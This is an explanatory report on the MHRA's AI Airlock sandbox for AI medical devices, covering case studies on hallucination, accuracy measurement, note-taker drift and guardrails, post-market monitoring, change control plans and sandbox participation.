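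OncoFlow used 9,000 tissue and 3,000 radiology reports on breast cancer patients from Barts Health NHS Trust. It used 80% for training and split the rest between testing and validation. Rule-based software could pick out dates and numbers but could not link related findings across reports written in different styles. The best language model extracted the clinical facts with up to 90% accuracy. In the matching task, the best model found the relevant European or NICE guidance 92% of the time and the right drug protocol every time.

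The simple software was too weak to be a real alternative, so the study did not show how much accuracy doctors would have to give up for a clearer explanation. OncoFlow's results also qualify AutoMedica's. OncoFlow also used retrieval, but reported a hallucination rate of 3.4% and found that its model tended to overgeneralise where the guidelines had gaps. Retrieval reduces hallucinations, but by how much depends on the task and the sources.

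OncoFlow explained the model's output using two techniques, SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each piece of information contributed to a result. Whether the cancer had spread to distant parts of the body was among the most influential factors. The firm also had the model write out its reasoning, which made mistakes easier to trace, but this reasoning can also be wrong because it comes from the same model.

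The firm then asked 16 clinicians what kind of explanation they wanted. Twelve said that understanding the AI's reasoning was extremely important. Seven wanted a full breakdown of the data and logic, six preferred step-by-step reasoning, and three were happy with a brief summary. In an MHRA workshop, experts agreed that the right explanation depends on who needs it. Developers have to find faults, regulators need evidence that the whole system is safe, clinicians must decide whether to trust one result, and patients need plain language.

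For the hypothetical firm with the melanoma tool, this could mean telling the GP that a photograph was too blurred for a confident score, telling the regulator how accuracy varies with skin tone, and telling the patient that software helped assess the mole.

The survey recorded what clinicians like, but nobody tested whether the explanations helped doctors spot wrong recommendations. The MHRA notes that an explanation can instead lead users to rely on the AI too much. It also points out that regulators already accept many devices that nobody can fully explain, including some used in high-risk settings. A developer therefore cannot assume that a particular chart or method is necessary or sufficient for approval.

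### PANProfiler: when the comparison test may be wrong

Two phase 2 firms make IVD software that reads images of tissue slides. They raised the basic problem that measuring accuracy requires somebody to decide what the right answer is.

PANProfiler Colorectal, made by Panakeia, looks for signs that a bowel tumour cannot properly repair errors in its DNA. Doctors use this information to help choose treatment and usually get it from an extra laboratory test. PANProfiler instead analyses an image of a routine slide and reports the tumour as stable, unstable or indeterminate. It already has a UKCA mark.

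Panakeia tested the software on 2,636 slides from 791 patients at a hospital in Leeds. The person who ran the software did not know the laboratory results. Panakeia reported that the software found 97.9% of unstable cases (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 93.8% of stable cases (its specificity).

The published percentages match the following counts, which can be worked out from them:

| Laboratory result | Software: unstable | Software: stable | Total |
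|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable | 274 | 6 | 280 |
| Stable | 113 | 1,716 | 1,829 |

The counts add up to 2,109 slides, so the accuracy figures leave out the 527 slides, a fifth of the total, on which the software gave no definite answer. Leaving them out is defensible if those cases still go to the laboratory, but a buyer needs to know both how accurate the software is and how often it gives a definite answer. Panakeia also reports a "test replacement rate" of 80%, the share of cases in which the software could replace the laboratory test. Each patient contributed more than three slides on average, and slides from the same tumour tend to look alike, so the evidence is weaker than 2,109 separate cases would be.

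These figures are sensitivity and specificity only if the laboratory test is always correct. If it can be wrong, 274 out of 280 is the positive percent agreement, which is calculated the same way but measures only how often the two tests agree.

If, for example, the laboratory had wrongly called 20 of the 113 disputed slides stable, the software would have been right about all 20, and its true specificity would be 94.9% instead of 93.8%. The two tests could also make the same mistake on the same slide, and comparing them would not reveal it.

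The MHRA concluded that measures of agreement may be more appropriate when the comparison test is imperfect. Workshop participants thought regulators would still require sensitivity and specificity, and expected manufacturers to choose and justify any further measures. The most informative approach would be to report both kinds of measure and settle the disputed cases with a third test.

Some traditional requirements for IVDs also need adapting for software. A blood test has a lowest concentration it can detect, but PANProfiler does not measure a substance. Workshop participants suggested the equivalent could be the smallest amount of tumour on a slide from which the software can give a reliable result.

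All the test slides came from one hospital. Stains and scanners differ between laboratories and affect what the software detects, and Panakeia acknowledges that its findings need checking at several sites.

### Octopath: software that finds more than the experts

Octopath's software also examines tissue slides. Among other tasks, it finds mitoses, which are dividing cells that indicate how fast a tumour is growing. Octopath reported that the software found 32% more mitoses than pathologists did. The company raised this result in phase 2's IVD workshop on 20 February 2026, which the MHRA describes in its *AI Airlock AI In Vitro Diagnostics Simulation Report*.

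At least some of the extra cells the software detected were probably dividing cells that the pathologists had missed. Octopath also used molecular staining, which marks dividing cells chemically, and a high proportion of the software's detections matched the stain. Treating the pathologists' count as correct would make these cells false alarms, so a tool would score worse the more of them it found.

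Using the stain as the reference would show whether the software counts correctly, but not whether a higher count is good for patients. Doctors set the cut-offs for grading some cancers based on what pathologists could see through a microscope. A tool that finds a third more dividing cells could push some patients into a higher grade, and perhaps into harsher treatment, even though their cancer is no worse. Octopath would need to show either that its counts predict patients' outcomes or that the cut-offs should change.

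Octopath took part only in workshops. The MHRA treats the 32% figure as an illustration of the problem, and the Airlock did not test it as a performance result.

### TORTUS: a note-taker that goes beyond its purpose

Tortus AI has declared its note-taking software, TORTUS, a Class I device on the basis that it supports documentation and that a clinician reviews every note. The firm wanted to know how often the software wrote something that could influence a clinical decision and whether its two safeguards prevented this.

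One safeguard, which the firm calls the Shell, compares the draft with the transcript and removes or corrects anything the transcript does not support. The other, the Context Guardrail, checks the extra text a clinician can type in and is meant to block instructions outside the product's purpose, such as a request for a diagnosis.

To measure what it calls drift, Tortus AI split each note into short passages and identified those that the transcript did not support. A language model then judged whether each unsupported passage could change a diagnosis or medication, or affect a clinical decision in any other way. If it judged that any passage could, the whole note counted as drifting.

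The firm ran this test on simulated consultations and on real ones. For the real ones, it built a system that processed consultations in the background, without storing patients' data or changing the notes that clinicians received. The table shows the share of notes with at least one drifting passage:

| Safeguards switched on | Simulated consultations | Real consultations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 39% |
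| Context Guardrail only | 42% | 30% |
| Shell only | 13% | 17% |
| Both | 10% | 20% |

The MHRA's programme report describes a fall from 39% to 20% with the safeguards on. The breakdown shows that the Shell was responsible for the fall, because in real use it did at least as well alone as with the Context Guardrail.

The 30% figure, which seems to contradict this by suggesting that the Context Guardrail also helped on its own, is probably a misprint. Tortus AI's statistical analysis found that the Context Guardrail had no significant effect in real use. The share of individual passages that drifted also hardly changed, at 2.9% with no safeguards and 2.8% with the Context Guardrail. In a yes-or-no measure, the share of notes that drift determines the standard deviation, a measure of spread. The standard deviation printed next to the 30% is 0.49, which corresponds to a share of about 40%.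 In all the other rows, the two figures match.

The two settings gave different results because the users behaved differently. For the simulations, Tortus AI added a troublesome instruction to every consultation, such as a request to include the most likely diagnosis and a treatment plan. Real clinicians typed extra text in only about 15% of consultations and seldom tried to steer the software, so the Context Guardrail had very little to block.

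The safeguard may still be worth having, because a single clinician's request for a treatment plan can produce a note that goes beyond the product's purpose. But a manufacturer that relied on the simulation alone would have overestimated how much the safeguard does day to day. The MHRA similarly concluded that testing against deliberate misuse can prepare a product for rare situations while missing the variety of normal use.

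The test counted passages of varying seriousness equally, so the 39% is not the share of notes with a wrong diagnosis. One flagged passage recorded advice to seek help if symptoms got worse, which the clinician had never given. Another stated that the patient had no known exposure to asbestos, although nobody had discussed it. Both could matter. The test also relied on a language model to assess what might affect a decision, which raises the circularity problem from the Philips study.

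Drift in this sense does not automatically put a product in a higher class either, because the class depends on the intended purpose. According to the regulatory analysis published with the case study, hallucinations are a safety and performance risk that the maker must control, whereas functions designed to support decisions may extend the intended purpose. Tortus AI goes further, arguing that unintended output can move a product into "Class IIa functional territory". This argument has practical force, because an invented diagnosis can harm a patient whether or not anyone intended it. But if every error that could influence a decision changed a device's class, hardly any note-taking software could stay in Class I.

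Tortus AI also reported precision, the share of passages in a note that the transcript or the clinician's extra text supports. In real use, precision rose from 97.0% to 98.9% with both safeguards on. Precision does not measure omissions, such as a patient's penicillin allergy missing from a note, and the firm did not report how much the notes left out.

### Why checking weakens as trust grows

TORTUS depends on clinicians to read and correct each draft. According to the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, the experts who discussed the product in February 2026 described a "reliance bias paradox", in which clinicians see less reason to check the system as it proves more accurate, so their checks provide less protection.

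An invented example shows how a better product could lead to worse records. Suppose the first version of a note-taking tool makes a serious error in 50 of every 1,000 notes. Clinicians read carefully because they often find mistakes, and they catch 45, which leaves 5 in the records. An improved version makes a serious error in only 10 of every 1,000 notes. Clinicians now find mistakes so rarely that they skim, and they catch only 4. That leaves 6 errors in the records, although the software makes a fifth as many.

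The Airlock did not measure whether this happens with TORTUS. The evidence is the judgement of the workshop's experts, although a pilot study by Newton's Tree found that readers of chest X-rays at one of two sites agreed with the AI more often over time. The idea is plausible because people generally stop looking for things they almost never find.

Manufacturers often name human review as a control on risk, and that control fails if review becomes a formality, even if the software and its instructions have not changed. The MHRA now advises manufacturers to treat human oversight as something that can change during a product's life. Workshop participants suggested monitoring how long users spend on a note and how much they edit it. These signals are easy to collect but hard to interpret, since a quick review may mean that the clinician is careless or that the note is good. A more direct check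 would be to give clinicians drafts with known errors in a training session and count how many they correct.

Some of the Airlock's experts wanted automated transcription to make fewer than one error per 100, but clinicians conceded that they could not guarantee 99% accuracy themselves. The experts therefore favoured judging errors by both frequency and severity, so that a wrong allergy would count for more than a misspelt name.

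### Numan: harmless features that add up

Numan treats obesity and other conditions online. Its app includes Nu, an AI coach that chats with patients about diet, exercise and habits. Numan regards Nu as a wellbeing product, not a medical device.

To find out when that would stop being true, it described four versions of Nu to the workshop:

1. general lifestyle advice, with no personal data
2. advice based on the user's diet, sleep, activity or weight
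3. support based on blood test results that a clinician has reviewed
4. a coach that combines clinical data with a memory of earlier conversations and advice tailored to the user.

The participants were comfortable with general advice but became more doubtful when Nu explained a person's own blood results. They saw personalisation as much more significant when combined with clinical data, but did not think it was decisive on its own.

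The combined effect is clearest with iron. Storing a blood result is record-keeping, saving a chat history is a convenience, and a tip about eating more lentils is general health advice. But if Nu tracks a fall in a user's iron over six months, tells her that she may be deficient and suggests a supplement, it is close to monitoring and treating a condition. Numan could have added these small features one at a time without ever deciding to make a medical device. The MHRA therefore advises manufacturers to assess each addition and regularly review how their features work together.

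Whether advice counts as medical also depends on the setting. A suggestion to walk 10,000 steps a day is normally lifestyle advice, but participants felt it could count as medical advice for somebody taking an obesity drug. Nu is part of a service that prescribes such drugs.

When workshop participants discussed products in general, they treated labels and disclaimers as useful signs of whether something was a medical device, but when they looked at specific versions of Nu, they gave more weight to what it did. They thought that a notice such as "not a substitute for a doctor's advice" would not be enough if the product went on to interpret a patient's results. Examples of the product's actual answers are therefore better support for a developer's case than a well-written statement of purpose.

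Participants suggested technical restrictions instead, such as turning off diagnostic answers in a tool that is not meant to diagnose. They also warned that if a regulated or cautiously designed product blocks questions about blood results, its users may ask a general chatbot without those restrictions.

The workshop's participants did not find a precise boundary. They also discussed versions of Nu that do not exist yet, and technical problems prevented Numan from demonstrating its prototype. The participants ran out of time to answer whether Aegis, a separate system that checks Nu's messages for safety, could itself be a medical device.

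### What a developer could put in an approval file

The Airlock's results have not had the checks a reader might expect in a regulator's report. The MHRA did not examine the pilot firms' technical files or test data, and it treats the pilot's workshop findings as exploratory. The phase 2 firms' case studies are not MHRA policy.

A firm can still use its own results. AutoMedica could submit its comparison with ChatGPT-4o as evidence that retrieval controls the risk of hallucination, if it included the test plan, the questions, the answers and the upper limit of 0.7%. An Approved Body would want to know whether the product had changed since the test in February 2025, and would probably ask for tests with questions that the guidelines do not answer. The study could not support a claim that patients do better, because it involved no patients.

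Panakeia's study of 791 patients is closer to the evidence that an assessor expects, because it tested a finished product against laboratory results that the person running the software had not seen, though it came from one hospital. Tortus AI could use its background testing as evidence that it monitors the product in real use, and to support any application for a higher class. Philips would have to repeat its work on data new to the model for it to count as validation.

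Another company's results are much less useful. A firm with a different guideline assistant could cite AutoMedica's study to explain why it chose retrieval, but not to claim the same zero for its own product. Its sources, model and instructions would be different, and OncoFlow's 3.4% shows how much the outcome can vary. Similarly, Numan could use the workshop discussions to explain why it drew the line where it did, but not as proof that Nu is not a medical device.

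The most useful thing the melanoma firm could take from the Airlock is a better test. The firm could decide in advance how many melanomas to include, report how many photographs the tool could not score, and have a second pathologist settle disputed diagnoses. If the tool missed none of 100 melanomas on dark skin, the firm should state that the true miss rate could still be as high as 3%.

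## Monitoring and updating a product after approval

An approval is based on tests of one version of a product, on one set of data, with one group of users. All three can change afterwards. The maker may retrain its model, or the supplier of the underlying language model may retire it. A hospital may buy a new scanner, or its laboratory may change the chemicals it uses to stain slides. Clinicians who read all outputs carefully in the first month may skim them by the second year.

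Regulators have two tools for managing a product after approval. Post-market surveillance (PMS) shows how the product performs in use, and a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) authorises certain changes in advance. Surveillance can reveal a fault, but without a PCCP the maker may be unable to fix it quickly, because the repair could need a new assessment. Surveillance can also show whether an update made under the plan helped.

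### What the surveillance rules leave open

Great Britain's June 2025 rules added a new part on post-market surveillance to the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. They apply to every class of device, including in vitro diagnostics (IVDs). Manufacturers must plan their surveillance, collect data on devices in use, look for trends, correct faults and report serious incidents to the MHRA, normally within 15 days.

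The MHRA concedes that these requirements assume a fault appears as a distinct, detectable event. But AI performance can decline gradually. If the hypothetical melanoma tool went from missing 5 melanomas in 100 to missing 8, no single miss would look different from those the firm had expected from the start. The rules do not settle which aspects of an AI system a maker should monitor, how often, or how large a change should count as a warning.

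In the pilot, Newton's Tree's monitoring product, FAMOS, tracked 180 reports in real time at two hospitals to detect poor data, changes in the model's performance and signs that users relied too much on the AI. Over-reliance appeared at only one hospital, and the MHRA lists fatigue, time pressure, distraction and the readers' experience level as contributing factors there.

An incident-reporting system would probably have missed this, because the software had not changed and no patient had been harmed. But the study was small. If the hospitals contributed equally, each had 90 reports, so an agreement rate of 80% could be off by about 8 percentage points either way. Readers may also agree with an AI more often because they have learned that it is usually right. The finding fits the experts' worry that human review of Tortus AI's notes would weaken. It is a good reason to investigate a site,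 but it can't show that patients were at greater risk.

### Telling a real decline from chance

A maker that monitors accuracy needs to know how much its figures vary when nothing is wrong. Octopath's phase 2 workshop discussed a scenario in which a model's sensitivity averaged about 91%, just above a 90% threshold, but its results varied noticeably from week to week because the patient population changed. Participants agreed that this instability could matter even when the average met the threshold.

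Some of the swings could also be chance. If the true sensitivity is *p* and the maker measures it on *n* positive cases, about 95% of results will fall within 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) of the true value. The numbers of cases below are invented:

| Positive cases | Margin either way | Expected range around 91% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.6 points | 85.4% to 96.6% |
| 400 | 2.8 points | 88.2% to 93.8% |
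| 2,500 | 1.1 points | 89.9% to 92.1% |

With 100 positive cases a week, a product's measured sensitivity could be 87% one week and 95% the next even if its performance had not changed. If the maker investigated every week below 90%, it would raise a false alarm in about 29% of weeks, or 15 times a year. If it investigated only results below the expected range, it could overlook a real decline. For example, if the true sensitivity fell to 85%, the product would miss two-thirds more cases than before, but the weekly check would fail to flag the drop more than 40% of the time.

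With 2,500 cases, a fall to 89.5% would be clearly distinguishable from chance variation. Whether it matters depends on what the cases are. Missing one or two more dividing cells in every 100 on a slide will seldom change a tumour's grade, but the same fall in detecting melanoma would mean 15 more missed cancers in every 1,000 patients with the disease.

The MHRA wants thresholds to be clinically meaningful as well as statistically detectable. A maker should first decide how large a decline in performance would harm patients, then work out how many cases it needs to detect a decline of that size. If it needs 2,500 cases and sees 100 a week, collecting them would take 25 weeks, and a sudden fault could do a lot of damage in that time. The maker could use two alarms, one for a large drop in a single week and another for a small drop that persists over several months.

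Both alarms work only if someone establishes the right answer for each case, including cases the software cleared. For the melanoma tool, that means also following up patients the GP never referred.

### The parts of a change plan

The Airlock's most detailed test of a change plan used Safe Summarisation, a tool NHS England is developing. Its large language model reads staff notes from a patient's hospital stay and drafts a summary for tasks such as discharge letters and handovers. It first extracts word-for-word quotations, then summarises them. A clinician can accept each section, edit it or have somebody rewrite it.

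According to the MHRA, a plan should set out what may change, under what conditions, with what evidence and how to reverse it. NHS England's version covered these points as follows:

| Part of the plan | Question it answers | Safe Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted changes | What may the maker alter? | The prompts (written instructions to the model), the reference material, the underlying language model and the monitoring measures |
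| Triggers | What justifies a change? | A supplier withdraws support for a model, users report a problem, or performance declines |
| Evidence | What must the maker test first? | The old and new versions on the same notes, with a short clinical review |
| Thresholds | What result allows the change? | No measure significantly worse and no increase in risk |
| Rollback | How can the maker undo it? | A return to an earlier safe version or to summaries written by hand |

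When the team starts a planned change, the monitoring system flags the relevant measures for review. These measures include how often the tool makes things up, whether the notes support the summary (groundedness) and how much the summary leaves out (completeness). A failed check blocks the change. Because the team tracks the same measures in daily use, it can compare an update directly with the version it would replace.

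In its first test, NHS England replaced Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. Before running anything, the team compared the two models' designs for differences that might matter. The newer model refuses sensitive requests less often, so it might extract passages about overdoses or self-harm that the older one had left out. The team recommended extra tests on notes containing such passages.

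It then ran both versions on two weeks of synthetic notes and had a language model score the summaries. Completeness and conciseness improved, but readability fell, apparently because the newer model included more information. NHS England's criteria did not allow any measure to get significantly worse, so on a strict reading the upgrade failed.

The strict reading is safe as long as the old model remains available. If the supplier is about to withdraw it, blocking the upgrade leaves the hospital without a supported version. A workable plan therefore has to rank its measures. It might allow readability to fall to a fixed minimum if completeness improves, but never allow more invented facts. NHS England concluded that automatic scores could detect the change, but people had to interpret it.

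The team had also expected groundedness to improve, but that score stayed at its maximum of 1.0 in 500 repeated runs on one set of notes, so an update could not score higher. Completeness scores varied widely even though the notes were the same. The team had not calibrated the scoring model to match clinicians' judgement. A threshold on such a score would block some good updates and let some bad ones through.

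NHS England therefore turned to a second measure of completeness. Clinicians drew up 49 questions that a good summary should answer. A language model answers each question once from the full notes and once from the summary, and software compares the two answers. If the notes contain an answer and the summary doesn't, that question scores zero. The measure checks for facts that clinicians care about, although it still relies on a language model to find them.

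The second test changed only the prompt. Telling the model it was a senior consultant made the summaries more complete, and telling it it was an administrative assistant made them more readable. Like the model swap, a few sentences of instruction measurably changed the output.

The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* reports that participants thought a plan could cover small prompt changes but usually not a switch to another version of the underlying model. NHS England's plan included such switches. Caution is reasonable, because a new model can change many behaviours at once. But a maker that can never include a switch in its plan will need a new assessment whenever its supplier retires a model.

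### When the alarm does not go off

A change plan helps only if the maker notices that something is wrong. In its third test, NHS England simulated four weeks of notes and introduced an invented disease halfway through. The monitoring scores did not reflect the change. The language model inferred the rough meaning of the unfamiliar word from the surrounding symptoms, so the quality of the summaries did not drop. The model that scored the summaries had no information about the disease either, and would have made the same mistakes.

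The team then removed the symptoms and other context from the new patients' notes, leaving only the disease's name. Completeness fell, the system raised a warning, and performance returned to its earlier level after the team gave the model information about the disease. This showed that the repair worked, but only on a fault the team had made unrealistically obvious. NHS England concluded that checking incoming notes for unfamiliar content and acting quickly on user feedback would work better than relying on a second language model.

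NHS England also planned to test whether it could detect users who had stopped checking the summaries, but dropped the test because the tool had no established users. A related project recorded how much clinicians edited each draft before accepting it, but this measure is as ambiguous here as it is for Tortus AI's notes.

### Thresholds with few patients

Eye2Gene analyses scans of the retina to help diagnose inherited eye diseases. One of its models predicts whether a patient has such a disease, and a second ranks 63 genes by how likely each is to be the cause. Genetic testing is the standard way to check the second model, but it is inconclusive in more than 40% of these cases. For those patients, the developers cannot tell whether the ranking was right, so they would not detect a fall in its accuracy.

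The confirmed cases may not represent the rest. Laboratories probably find it easier to confirm results for well-understood genes, and the software may also do best on those. Its measured accuracy could then stay level while the software got worse for patients with poorly understood conditions.

The firm proposed a plan that would let it update the first model as long as its accuracy stayed between 70% and 98%. The upper limit was a check against overfitting, in which a model learns its test material too closely and does worse on new patients. The lower limit was generous, since the model had scored 93% on independent test data and the plan would have allowed its errors to rise from 7 in 100 patients to 30. The workshop found that the plan needed much more detail, especially on how the firm would decide about changes.

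The firm developing Eye2Gene also hopes to add genes as evidence accumulates. It discussed naming all roughly 300 known genes in the intended purpose, while the label would list only the 63 that the software can identify. Each addition might then count as a planned change. Participants wanted the label to match what the firm had validated, and they objected to a broad purpose without supporting data. A broad purpose also makes a change plan harder to approve, because the assessor has to consider many more kinds of patient and ways the software could fail.

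DeepX Health's software assesses photographs of skin lesions for possible cancer, much like the hypothetical firm's tool. Skin cancer is common, but UK collections contain few images of darker skin. DeepX asked whether the plan could authorise retraining in advance, for use if a performance gap was discovered after sale. Participants supported the idea in principle, provided the changes stayed within agreed limits and did not alter the software's intended purpose.

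The gap is hard to detect. If the clinics using the melanoma tool see 250 melanomas a year, 10 of them on dark skin, the firm would have 50 such cases after five years. If the tool caught about 95% of them, the margin of error would be roughly 6 points either way, so the firm could not rule out a true rate of 90%. The firm would probably have retrained the model several times by then, so the 50 cases would be spread across different versions.

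DeepX therefore wants to use images from other countries, or synthetic ones. Foreign images may come from different cameras and clinics, and synthetic images can repeat the biases of the data used to generate them. Britain has not settled whether either is acceptable as evidence, and participants warned that retraining to help one group could make results worse for another. So the plan should require the maker to test the retrained product on each group separately before release, using real images that were not used for training.

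### Which changes are significant?

If a change falls outside a change plan, the maker has to decide whether it is significant enough to need the assessor's attention. The MHRA tried out a draft flowchart for this decision in the February 2026 workshop. Its steps cover whether the intended purpose changes, then how the product or model changes, and finally how this affects benefits and risks.

Participants found a few cases fairly easy to judge. Extending a tool from adults to children would probably be a significant change, and so would giving the public a tool made for professionals. A change that puts the device in a higher risk class should never go through a change plan. Retraining was much harder to judge. Some participants thought any retraining creates a new model, while others would treat it as an update if the architecture (the model's basic structure) stayed the same and the results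 were at least as good.

The size of a technical change is a poor guide to its risk. DeepX also explored removing the step in which a clinician confirms the AI's recommendation. The firm would not need to alter the model, but the patient would lose a safeguard and the device might move to a higher risk class. A display change that shifts a decimal point could also be dangerous, though a programmer might regard it as trivial.

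Panakeia raised the opposite question, of whether a clear improvement can be significant. It compared two versions of PANProfiler Colorectal, its software for finding repair faults in bowel tumours:

| Measure | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 1.1 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95.6% | 96.0% |
| Specificity | 92.1% | 95.3% |
| Overall accuracy | 92.9% | 95.4% |
| Share of cases with a definite answer | 53.5% | 80.6% |

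Panakeia had refined its data and optimised the model without changing the intended purpose, clinical claims or risk class. Workshop participants thought such an update might count as non-significant if it stayed within limits set in advance.

The largest difference is in the last row. Out of 1,000 cases, version 1.0 would give about 535 definite answers, of which 38 would be wrong. Version 1.1 would give about 806, of which 37 would be wrong. Version 1.1 is clearly better, but in a hospital that skips the laboratory test after a definite answer, about 270 more cases per 1,000 would depend on the software alone. An assessor might reasonably want to examine that increase, even though every measure of accuracy improved.

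The evidence for the improvement is also limited. The range for version 1.1's sensitivity is 88.8% to 99.2%, so the 0.4-point difference between the versions doesn't by itself show a real change in sensitivity. Both results came from one hospital's slides. A maker that tests every new version on the same slides may gradually choose models that suit those slides, so a change plan should provide for fresh test cases.

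Small changes can also add up. Suppose a plan allows an update if sensitivity falls by no more than one percentage point from the previous version. Five updates could each pass and together take the melanoma tool from 95% to 90%. The simplest remedy is to compare every version with both the previous version and the one the assessor originally approved. Workshop participants wanted plans to state when the combined effect of small changes requires a new assessment.

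### Change plans in British and EU law

The regulations in force in Great Britain do not provide for change plans. The duty to report significant changes comes from the old EU directives, and the accompanying guidance is dated. Many manufacturers consult newer EU guidance written for different legislation, and Approved Bodies are still working out how to treat AI. Panakeia reports that manufacturers often resubmit everything for modest improvements as a precaution.

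The draft Medical Devices (Amendment) Regulations 2026 would give plans a legal basis. A maker would need an approved plan, along with a sound quality system, risk management and post-market data to support the changes, according to Medilink South West's *Draft Medical Devices (amendment) Regulations 2026*. The government had scheduled the legislation for 2026, according to the MHRA's *Implementation of the future regulations*, but by early December there was no sign that it had become law.

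The draft provisions cover only devices that an Approved Body oversees, which leaves out Class I devices and general IVDs, the lowest-risk group of tests. PANProfiler Colorectal is a general IVD, and NHS England intends to declare Safe Summarisation as Class I. Neither product would therefore be able to use a change plan under the new law, though both are among the Airlock's main examples for such plans.

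The exclusion makes sense in theory, since a maker that needs no outside assessment has no reassessment to avoid, but it also means that nobody outside the company has to check updates. The melanoma firm could retrain its model every month on its own responsibility if it declared the tool as Class I, but would need an Approved Body to agree to its plan if it accepted Class IIa. This gives firms one more reason to choose the lower class, as the National Commission has already found many AI makers do.

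The government has also decided to recognise CE-marked devices in Great Britain indefinitely, according to Healthcare Today's *Government confirms indefinite recognition of CE-marked medical devices* (2026). A firm that sells a device in Britain under its CE mark will presumably have to follow the EU's rules on changes to the device, whatever the new British regulations allow.

Under the MDR, makers must tell their notified body about planned substantial changes. For the highest-risk devices, they need approval before any change that could affect safety or performance. The EU's best-known guidance on significant change, MDCG 2020-3 for devices and MDCG 2022-6 for IVDs, covers only how far makers may alter older products still on sale under transitional rules. Broadly, it treats a new diagnostic feature as a significant change, but not the correction of a minor error. It was not written for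 models that are retrained every few months, but makers use it because there is little other guidance.

Article 43(4) of the AI Act separately requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. For systems that continue to learn after sale, it exempts changes that the maker determined at the first assessment and described in the technical documentation. The Act's definition of a substantial modification also excludes changes that the maker planned at that assessment, so the melanoma firm, which would release each retrained model as a new version, should be able to rely on a plan too.

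This exemption applies only to the AI Act's assessment. The firm still has duties to its notified body under the MDR, so a retraining that the AI Act treats as planned could need the notified body's attention as a change to a medical device. Because the same notified body will check compliance with both laws, it makes sense for the firm to submit one plan and ask for a review under both. The AI Act's rule does not apply to medical devices until 2 August 2028, and the pending proposal to move devices to another part of the Act could change it before then.

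### Who has to act on a warning?

The maker has the main legal responsibility. It chooses the measures and thresholds, investigates any decline in performance, corrects the device and reports serious incidents. But hospitals hold most of the information the maker needs, and they control some of the causes of a decline. Octopath asked who would be liable if a hospital changed its staining method, ignored the maker's instructions for checking the software afterwards, and got worse results. The workshop did not settle this.

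NHS clinical safety standards place considerable duties on organisations that use health software, whereas medical device law focuses on makers. Participants said this leaves hospitals and makers unsure who must keep a service running when the AI fails. The question becomes urgent when an AI tool is rolled back, because a hospital that has organised its staff around automatic summaries may not have enough people to write them by hand the next morning. Going back to working without AI is safe only if the hospital has prepared for it.

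A supplier can also cause problems by updating a language model used in a device, even when it has none of the manufacturer's duties. NHS England dealt with this by recording exactly which version it used and controlling when to change it. A small firm that relies on a supplier's constantly updated service may learn of an update only when its own results change.

The regulator, the MHRA, can investigate reports and require action, but it does not watch each product's daily performance. The pilot found that clinicians and makers underused the existing reporting systems, including the Yellow Card scheme, through which anyone can report a problem with a device or medicine. Participants in the later workshop suggested adding a button to each product for marking an output as right or wrong, with a link to Yellow Card. This would cost little, but it would mainly catch mistakes that users notice.

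Makers should not use a change plan to bypass the MHRA. Workshop participants distinguished a planned rollback, for example when an update performs slightly worse, from an urgent danger to patients. If patients are in urgent danger, the maker must use the existing procedure for safety corrections and inform the regulator.

For the melanoma tool, a clear agreement might require the clinic to send biopsy results every month and the firm to calculate the miss rate within a week. If the rate crossed the threshold, the firm would withdraw the latest version, and GPs would refer any mole that worried them, regardless of the tool's score, until the firm found the cause. The clinic would also need to know which version it was using. Clinicians at the workshop disliked silent updates but did not want constant notifications. They preferred a record they could consult at any time, with alerts only for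 changes that matter to patients.

### Months of testing and years of use

An Airlock project lasts about six months, which is long enough to test whether the steps in a change plan work. NHS England could show that its checks detected a new model or prompt, that its criteria could stop an update, and that it could repair a known fault. It used only synthetic notes, and the MHRA's case study report describes its framework as plausible but not proven in live conditions.

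Six months is too short to learn whether the thresholds are right. That requires several real updates, enough patients in each important group to detect a decline in performance, and users who have had time to become complacent. For rare diseases, confirming the correct diagnosis may take longer than the project lasts. By running successive versions of its model on several years of archived records, a firm could learn how the software performs as patients and equipment change, but not how clinicians' behaviour would have changed.

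Long-term compliance depends mostly on what happens after the sandbox. A useful project would leave the maker with a tested plan, named people responsible for each step, and a date for checking whether the thresholds worked. The MHRA's third phase focuses on surveillance and has three years of funding. That is long enough to follow a product through several updates if the agency keeps in touch with participants after their tests end.

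## Whether small developers benefit

Small firms submit most applications to the AI Airlock, and the MHRA rejects nearly nine in ten applicants. Developers who get in report learning a great deal but spending considerable staff time. The MHRA's commissioned evaluators did not measure whether these developers reach the market sooner or more often than developers outside the programme. Researchers have made that comparison for financial firms, but in a different kind of sandbox.

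### Who applies and who gets in

The figures for the two completed phases are almost the same:

| | Pilot | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | About 40 | 51 |
| Share from micro and small firms (up to 50 people) | 77% | 76% |
| Admitted | 5 | 7 |
| Finished | 4 | 7 |

The MHRA puts the pilot total at about 40, but its breakdown by size adds up to 39: 17 firms with fewer than 10 people, 13 with 10 to 50, four medium-sized firms, three universities and two large enterprises. The Datasphere Initiative, which works on sandboxes around the world, gives 36 in its case study *MHRA* (2026).

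The MHRA sees the large share of small applicants in phase 2 as confirmation that the Airlock is valuable to them. But an application shows only that a firm hopes to benefit. The share may also reflect the makeup of the industry. Most medical technology companies in Europe are small, so they would submit most of the applications even if firms of every size were equally keen to join.

Size may have affected who got in. Philips must have been one of the two large enterprises that applied to the pilot, so at least one of the two won a place, compared with at most four of the other 37 applicants. Two companies are too few to show a bias, but the pilot's entry conditions favoured applicants who already had data and somewhere to run a test. In phase 2, NHS England took one of the three places that included testing in several settings, which left two for the other 50 applicants.

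The pilot's evaluators reported that the firms that met its conditions would have welcomed more ambitious projects. The typical phase 2 applicant was less advanced. About 68% had a working prototype or a product in pre-clinical development, and 14% had a product on sale.

### Two evaluations

The MHRA commissioned an outside evaluation of each phase and published summaries in its programme reports. For the pilot, a University of Nottingham team led by Professor Carl Macrae held 29 interview sessions with 25 people. The team interviewed two members of each participating company towards the end of test planning and again towards the end of the pilot. It also interviewed board and committee members, Approved Bodies and people who had attended the workshops, and held three focus groups with MHRA staff. It observed meetings and workshops, and read the programme's documents and feedback forms.

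For phase 2, the research agency Woodnewton interviewed participants, stakeholders and MHRA staff, observed some of the activities, and surveyed a wider group using rating scales and open questions. The published summary reports "consistently strong satisfaction" but does not give the number of respondents.

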